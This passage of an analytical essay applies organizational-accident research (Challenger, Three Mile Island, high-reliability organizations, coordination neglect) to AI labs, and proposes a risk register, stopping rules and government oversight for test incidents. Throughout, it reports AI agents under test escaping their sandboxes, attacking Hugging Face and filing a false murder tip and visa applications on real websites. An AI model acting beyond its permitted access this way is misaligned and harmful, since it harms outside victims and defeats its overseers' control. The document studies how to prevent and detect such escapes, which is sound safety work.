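Vaughan argues that organizations of very different kinds share features such as hierarchy, divided labour and conflict, so the same process can appear in each. On this view, lessons from a space agency in 1986 could apply to a software company in 2026. In her method, a researcher first explains each case in its own terms, in enough detail for the differences to show, because the case may turn out to be an example of something else. Only then does the researcher compare cases and use the differences to correct the theory.

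Vaughan's method led her to abandon her own first hypothesis. She began studying Challenger as a case of misconduct, to go with her work on corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence. In the thirteenth month she looked closely at three supposed rule violations, concluded that they had followed NASA's rules, and developed the idea of normalization of deviance instead. In 1996, seven years before the loss of Columbia, she also warned that the conditions behind Challenger were returning. The warning is modest evidence in her favour, since she named no date or part, and a second accident at the same agency is weak evidence about a different industry.

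Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had argued hardest against the launch, also complained to her, "You make us sound like puppets." A comparison that looks for shared patterns can hide the choices of the people involved, such as the decision not to mention the O-rings to Aldrich.

By Vaughan's standard, the AI cases are not ready for much comparison. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet explain the advice of 27 June in its own terms, so anyone who calls it another Challenger is guessing at the explanation, which is the most important part.

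### How writers on AI have used Challenger

Barkett and colleagues look in AI laboratories for four pressures they draw from Challenger, Boeing and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant: the push to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weakening outside oversight. Their most useful parallel is the reversed burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced. Much of their evidence about AI comes from safety researchers who left laboratories and said that products came first. They concede that this evidence also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions.

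Barkett and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident as a sign that the worry is no longer hypothetical. It shows that agents can escape, but it would be a case of normalization of deviance only if staff had come to accept earlier warning signs as ordinary. They also grant that people in AI are more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were. Awareness is a weak defence, though, since Columbia's managers worked at an agency that had already lost Challenger.

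In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw a different lesson, that permission to object does little unless the objector has protected channels and real influence over the decision. They reject talk of risk "from AI" because they think harm arises from how people, organizations and machines interact. They cite a health-care model that used the cost of past treatment as a stand-in for illness. It underestimated Black patients' needs because their past treatment had cost less than that of other patients with the same conditions. This approach suits Grenfell and the 737 MAX very well. It suits the Hugging Face incident less well if it leads investigators to ignore why the agents kept looking for a way out, but an analysis of the whole system can include a model that pursues goals.

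Other writers have borrowed from research on organizations that avoid disaster. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) argues that in risky uses, people and AI together must work as a "high-reliability organization". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends that researchers adopt such organizations' habits, including a preoccupation with failure and a reluctance to simplify. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that the research might one day yield quantitative principles for delegating work to powerful AI. All three rely on research whose findings other scholars dispute.

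### Normal accidents and high reliability

Perrow developed normal accident theory after Three Mile Island, where about half of a reactor's core melted. Four small failures coincided. Three had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any of the four separately. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

Perrow's theory has two variables. A system is complex when its parts can interact in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. It is tightly coupled when its processes run fast, in a fixed order and with little slack, so that one failure spreads to the next. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow thinks occasional accidents there are inevitable however hard people try. He calls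 such accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, though they may be rare. He thinks society should redesign, shrink or abandon the most dangerous systems. He also thinks it may be impossible to run them in a way that meets both of their needs, because tight coupling requires quick decisions at the top and complexity requires decisions by the people on the spot.

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied organizations that seemed to escape this fate, above all US Navy aircraft carriers. No one on a carrier can know every task that safe flying requires. The ship has a steep formal hierarchy, but the researchers were surprised by how flexibly people worked day to day, which suggests that Perrow's dilemma has a practical solution. Related research on air traffic control and power grids described such organizations as training constantly,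 learning from small mistakes and agreeing that safety matters as much as output.

The navy's safety did improve. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that 776 naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015, though these counts aren't adjusted for how much the navy flew. Dulac and colleagues think the research on carriers proves less than it seems to, because the accident rate for carrier landings is still high compared with many other risky activities. The researchers also watched carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay or cancel flights, and studied only parts of larger organizations, such as flight operations.

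The two schools disagree more about terms than about facts. Perrow himself says that separation rules loosened the coupling of air traffic control, so its good safety record fits his theory. But that record also shows that designers can reduce the danger without abandoning the system. Dulac and colleagues criticize him for treating backups as the main engineering remedy, when designers can also remove a hazard or simplify the system.

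Perrow's theory predicts that serious accidents will continue even at well-run AI laboratories. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) applies the theory to AI, arguing that giving AI larger and more complex roles makes systems harder to understand and so leads to more accidents. Monitoring software could add unexpected interactions. A laboratory's research resembles Perrow's university, where people can usually postpone a step, but a thousand agents working on shared servers are much more tightly coupled. High-reliability research predicts instead that laboratories with good habits will have far fewer incidents than careless ones running similar models.

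Comparing incident rates across laboratories could test the two predictions, but the published figures are not good enough. For example, Anthropic and Irregular may not have counted the same things.

The known cases give Perrow's theory little direct support so far. He says Challenger was not a true system accident, because people made large, avoidable mistakes. The same seems true of the incidents at OpenAI and Irregular, since staff had warnings in one and could have tested the connection in the other.

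High-reliability research has a different weakness as a guide to AI. High-reliability researchers, quoted by Dulac and colleagues, say that people in the organizations they study "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". NASA did not understand the shuttle that well, and had more than 3,000 waivers in force for its critical parts. Laboratory staff can understand their computer networks nearly as well as a carrier's crew understands a flight deck, so the crew's habits should help them isolate a test. Those habits will help less when staff have to judge what a large model is trying to do, because nobody understands such a model that well.

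## Ways to assign a risk that several groups touch

People planning a large piece of work tend to think harder about dividing it than about combining the results. Heath and Staudenmayer (2000) argued in *Coordination neglect* that organizations often organize badly because their members' everyday ideas about how groups work lead them to neglect coordination. A company that gives its alignment, security and policy teams separate lists of risks may be making the same mistake.

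### The Lego experiment

In *The team scaling fallacy*, Staats, Milkman and Fox (2012) tested one consequence of this idea. They asked teams of two or four business students to build a human figure from 50 Lego pieces. During planning, team members could look at a finished model one at a time. The teams were then timed as they built it from memory. Students on another campus forecast how much labour the teams would need and earned a bonus for accuracy. In a second experiment, teams built a 188-piece set, and the builders also made forecasts.

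The figures below are person-minutes, so a team of four that builds for ten minutes uses 40.

| Task | Team size | Actual labour | Outsiders' forecast | Builders' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-piece figure | 2 | 36.3 | 22.9 | not asked |
| 50-piece figure | 4 | 52.6 | 30.1 | not asked |
| 188-piece set | 2 | 72.4 | 50.0 | 34.1 |
| 188-piece set | 4 | 111.5 | 47.1 | 42.8 |

The teams of four finished sooner, taking about 13 minutes on the figure compared with 18 for the smaller teams, but they used 45 per cent more labour on the figure and 54 per cent more on the set. Forecasters were too optimistic about every team, especially the teams of four. When outsiders explained their forecasts for the set, 54 per cent mentioned an advantage of a bigger team and 38 per cent mentioned a drawback.

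Staats and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,118 projects at a software company, where professionals made the forecasts. The effect was small: projects with 18 more people had underestimates about 3.5 percentage points larger, and part of that may be because late projects took on more staff. These studies show that planners budget too little for joining work together, which makes it more plausible that they also forget to put anyone in charge of it, but none of the studies measured missed hazards.

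The number of boundaries between groups grows faster than the number of groups. Among *n* groups there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so alignment, security and policy teams make three pairs. Adding an outside tester, a cloud company and a regulator makes six groups and 15 pairs. A plan that gives each of the six groups a job can still leave all 15 boundaries without an owner. Staats and colleagues suspect that a common planning method, which splits a project into its smallest practical pieces, makes the neglect of such boundaries worse.

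Better motivation will not necessarily help. *Coordination Problems in the Theory of the Firm* (2010) notes that highly motivated people often fail to coordinate, and criticizes scholars for studying motivation far more than coordination.

### Merging groups and sharing files

When information stays inside one group, an obvious remedy is to merge the groups, so that people who need the same facts share a manager and files. The merged team spends more time coordinating, as the Lego teams did, and may lose some independence, since a security specialist who joins the alignment team may soon share its assumptions. Merging can also fail to get the information shared. Four FBI employees worked in the CIA's Bin Ladin unit, and the FBI still did not learn of Mihdhar's visa. Working for the same company also did not close the gap between the OpenAI responders of 27 June and those of 5 July.

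Organizations can instead keep the groups separate and let each read the other's files. In the years after 2001, the US State Department made many of its diplomatic cables available on a secret military network that hundreds of thousands of people could use. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied more than 250,000 cables and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them that November. Some of the cables named people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence. The State Department then cut the network off from its database, so officials with a good reason to read the cables also lost access.

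An AI laboratory faces a similar choice. Records of hacking tests can contain working attack methods, and an employee with access to a model's weights could steal them. One compromise is to let everyone see that a record exists, with a one-line description and the name of someone who can release it. In June 2001 this would have given the FBI's New York agents a person to ask about the photographs. It would have failed if that person had not replied. The CIA deputy chief apparently did not reply when Dwight asked about his draft.

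### Coordinators and single owners

A coordinator collects what several groups know and tries to get somebody to act on it. This helps when groups share information but nobody is responsible for it. It also saves effort, because six groups need only six links to a coordinator instead of 15 to one another. But a warning that the coordinator puts in the wrong category misleads all six groups at once. Coordinators have done badly when they lacked authority. The National Counterterrorism Center could not direct operations, and in 2009 nobody fully followed up the warning about Abdulmutallab.

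A single named owner goes further, because one person has to answer for the risk until somebody resolves it. An owner would have had a reason to ask what became of a report that was on hold "for now". On paper, this remedy probably takes the least effort, but an owner needs time, expertise and access to the other groups' work. Colleagues may also relax once they know somebody else is responsible.

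Owners failed in at least three of the cases. Mulloy was responsible for the booster joint and waived its launch constraint six times. Rydon was responsible to its client for the whole Grenfell refurbishment and did not know what the panels were made of. The CIA branch responsible for Khalid Sheikh Mohammed was assigned to catch him, so it did not study what he was planning. An owner therefore needs a task that covers the whole risk and, preferably, no responsibility for the schedule. It also helps if someone else regularly asks for a list of open issues.

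### Writing down what each side assumes

To test its assumptions, each group can write down what it relies on another group to do, and the other group can then say whether it does that work. People seem to be bad at guessing what others do without asking. *Perspective neglect* (Williams, Lieberman and Amir, 2021) linked everyday coordination failures, such as crowding and long waits, to people's failure to consider what others were likely to do.

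Staats and colleagues suggest that dividing work into modules that connect only through well-defined interfaces might reduce the losses of larger teams, though they did not test this. A written list of assumptions is a kind of interface, and it could be as short as "Irregular will disconnect every test machine from the internet, and Anthropic will check before each run."

Such lists take time to write and go out of date. Boeing's safety assessment, for example, described a version of MCAS that the company had since changed. Signing an agreement also doesn't ensure that the groups follow it. The contracts at Grenfell set out the firms' duties, but the firms still expected one another to check the walls. Companies may avoid precise terms for fear of liability. The agreement is most useful when each line comes with a test that the group relying on it can run itself, such as trying to load an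 outside web page.

### Independent checkers and the right to stop

An independent checker can catch a group's mistaken assumptions about another, and can notice when a team has grown used to a warning sign. Using one costs money and exposes secrets to more people. The checker also needs to know enough to find the problem. NASA's outside advisory panel was independent but apparently never examined the booster joint, while Boeing's authorised representatives knew the aircraft well but depended on Boeing for their pay. As Sagan warned about redundancy, an extra checker may lead the others to do less. Cymek's experiments suggest that hiding the first checker's results from the second is an easy precaution.

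A clear right to stop addresses the last of the six mechanisms. Its main drawback is that people will sometimes stop harmless work. Pausing a run is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the run will do harm if it continues, *H* is the cost of that harm and *C* is the cost of the pause. If a day's pause costs a laboratory $100,000 and a break-in would do $10 million of damage, the laboratory should pause whenever the chance of a break-in is above 1 per cent.

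Whether a manager pauses a run depends on whose losses the manager counts. If a break-in would cause $10 million of damage, with $1 million falling on the laboratory and the rest on outsiders, and a pause would cost the laboratory $100,000, a manager who counts only the laboratory's losses will pause only when the chance of a break-in is above 10 per cent. A run with a 5 per cent chance would continue, even though stopping it would be better for everyone affected, taken together. This is a reason to give the right to pause to somebody whose job does not depend on the release date.

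People who have the right to stop an activity don't always use it, as happened at Thiokol before Challenger's launch and among NASA's safety staff during Columbia's last flight. Under OpenAI's new protocol, staff are expected to pause a run after a severe alert unless they can quickly show that the alert is false. Making the pause the default addresses part of this problem.

### A register for one risk

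The remedies can be combined for a single risk. The hypothetical register below shows how one laboratory might do this for the risk that a model under test acts on systems outside the test. Each step has an owner, and the register lists each owner's assumptions about the other groups and how to check them.

| Step | Owner | What the owner assumes about others | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Security engineer on duty | The test's builders have closed it off; alignment has listed the behaviours to watch for | Try to load an outside page before each run; plant a fake escape |
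| Classify | Alignment researcher on duty | Security passes on the agents' own messages as well as the network alerts | Open the original records |
| Stop | Security engineer on duty | Alignment will give a view within 30 minutes; managers will not reverse the pause | Hold an unannounced drill at night |
| Warn outsiders | Policy lead | Security can name the victims within a day; alignment reports harm even when no break-in occurred | Read the incident log weekly |
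| Investigate | Alignment lead | Security saved the records before repairing anything | Replay part of the incident from the saved records |
| Approve restarting | Executive with no release date to meet | Alignment and security can both explain the event; policy has reached the victims | Ask each for a signed answer |

One person should also own the whole risk. Otherwise, six careful owners could each finish their step and leave the next owner waiting. The overall owner could be the executive in the last row, who has to see all the answers anyway. Alignment classifies each event, but if alignment and security disagree, a good rule is for both to treat it as theirs until the investigation ends. An argument over whether a model's escape is an alignment or a security problem would then not delay the response.

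The register adds staffing costs. A week has 168 hours, so a post that is staffed around the clock needs at least five people working 40 hours each. The table has two such posts, which together need ten people. Paging staff at home would be cheaper, but they would respond more slowly. Alignment researchers are also likely to resent night duty that takes them away from research.

In Anthropic's hacking tests at Irregular, the step in the first row would have made the biggest difference. Loading an outside page before each run would have exposed the open connection before any model used it. Instead, some tests ran with the connection open for about six months. An alignment researcher in charge of classifying the incidents might also have replayed the records in July, and Anthropic might then have changed its view before September.

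Anthropic would not have stopped its hacking tests any sooner, because it halted them on the day it began searching its records. Warnings to the victims might have gone out a day or two sooner. Google would still have been silent for seven weeks, since one laboratory's policy lead has no authority over another laboratory or over Irregular.

That replay is an easy test for the register, which includes the connection check because of what happened at Irregular. The false murder tip in Philadelphia is a fairer test, and the register would have helped much less there. The tests were meant to use live websites, so a connection check would have found nothing wrong. A model filling in a form sets off few alarms, and the form was sent before anyone could have stopped the model. A policy lead who read about the tip would probably have called the police quickly, but only after somebody had noticed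 it. It would have been more useful for someone to ask before the test which websites the model would visit and who ran them.

### What governments are assigning

Some of these tasks now appear in political commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that companies should have: controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from all of them and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

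The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to these:

| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene the board's independent committee |

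The controls are meant to cover the risk in the register. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House wants them to keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". The internal team would be responsible for getting known faults fixed, and the auditor for checking which of a company's claims an outsider can confirm. The board committee could settle disputes between safety staff and the people who want to release a model, but probably not within 30 minutes. Nobody would be responsible for a fault that crosses from one company to another.

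The accord's commitments are voluntary, though Trump has called them morally binding. Stan points out that the accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could therefore meet every December deadline with an auditor who has signed a contract but not yet examined anything. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms partly as "police yourselves".

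The government has also begun to build a channel for warnings. Its Super Intelligence Force, led by four officials and chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other trouble early. Michael would be the first named official responsible for the hand-off from laboratory to government.

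The force's first case shows why it wants one. A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. Like the murder tip, these went through a form on a real government website, and a system designed for hacks might miss them. The force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting.

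Binding duties would have to come from legislators. As of early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on the most advanced AI, and none was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in which boundary they address most directly.

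| Bill | Status | Boundary it would give an owner | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version of a July bill | Laboratory and government, through evaluations and reporting | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | The decision to release a model, which would need approval | Harm during testing, before any release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Laboratory and overseer, through government evaluators inside companies; laboratory and victim, through liability | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

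The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would give somebody outside the company a clear right to stop a release. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still under test, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that carried out most of the attack, so a release licence would have come too late to prevent it.

The SAFE AI Act would have been more useful in that case. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have heard about the message board in June, though they could also have come to depend on the company's staff for information, as overseers often do. Making laboratories liable for unintended harm to third parties would also change the calculation in the stopping rule, because a laboratory that must pay the whole $10 million has a reason to pause at 1 per cent instead of 10.

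Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original FRONTIER Act in July, with duties that increased with the size of the developer. It required independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, whereas none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

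California, New York and Illinois already have AI laws covering transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If Congress passes a bill too, a laboratory might have to report one escape to three states, the Commerce Department and the Super Intelligence Force. Each of the five offices could then reasonably assume that another was following up. Adding a line to the federal law that specifies which office must reply to the laboratory, and by when, would take almost no effort.
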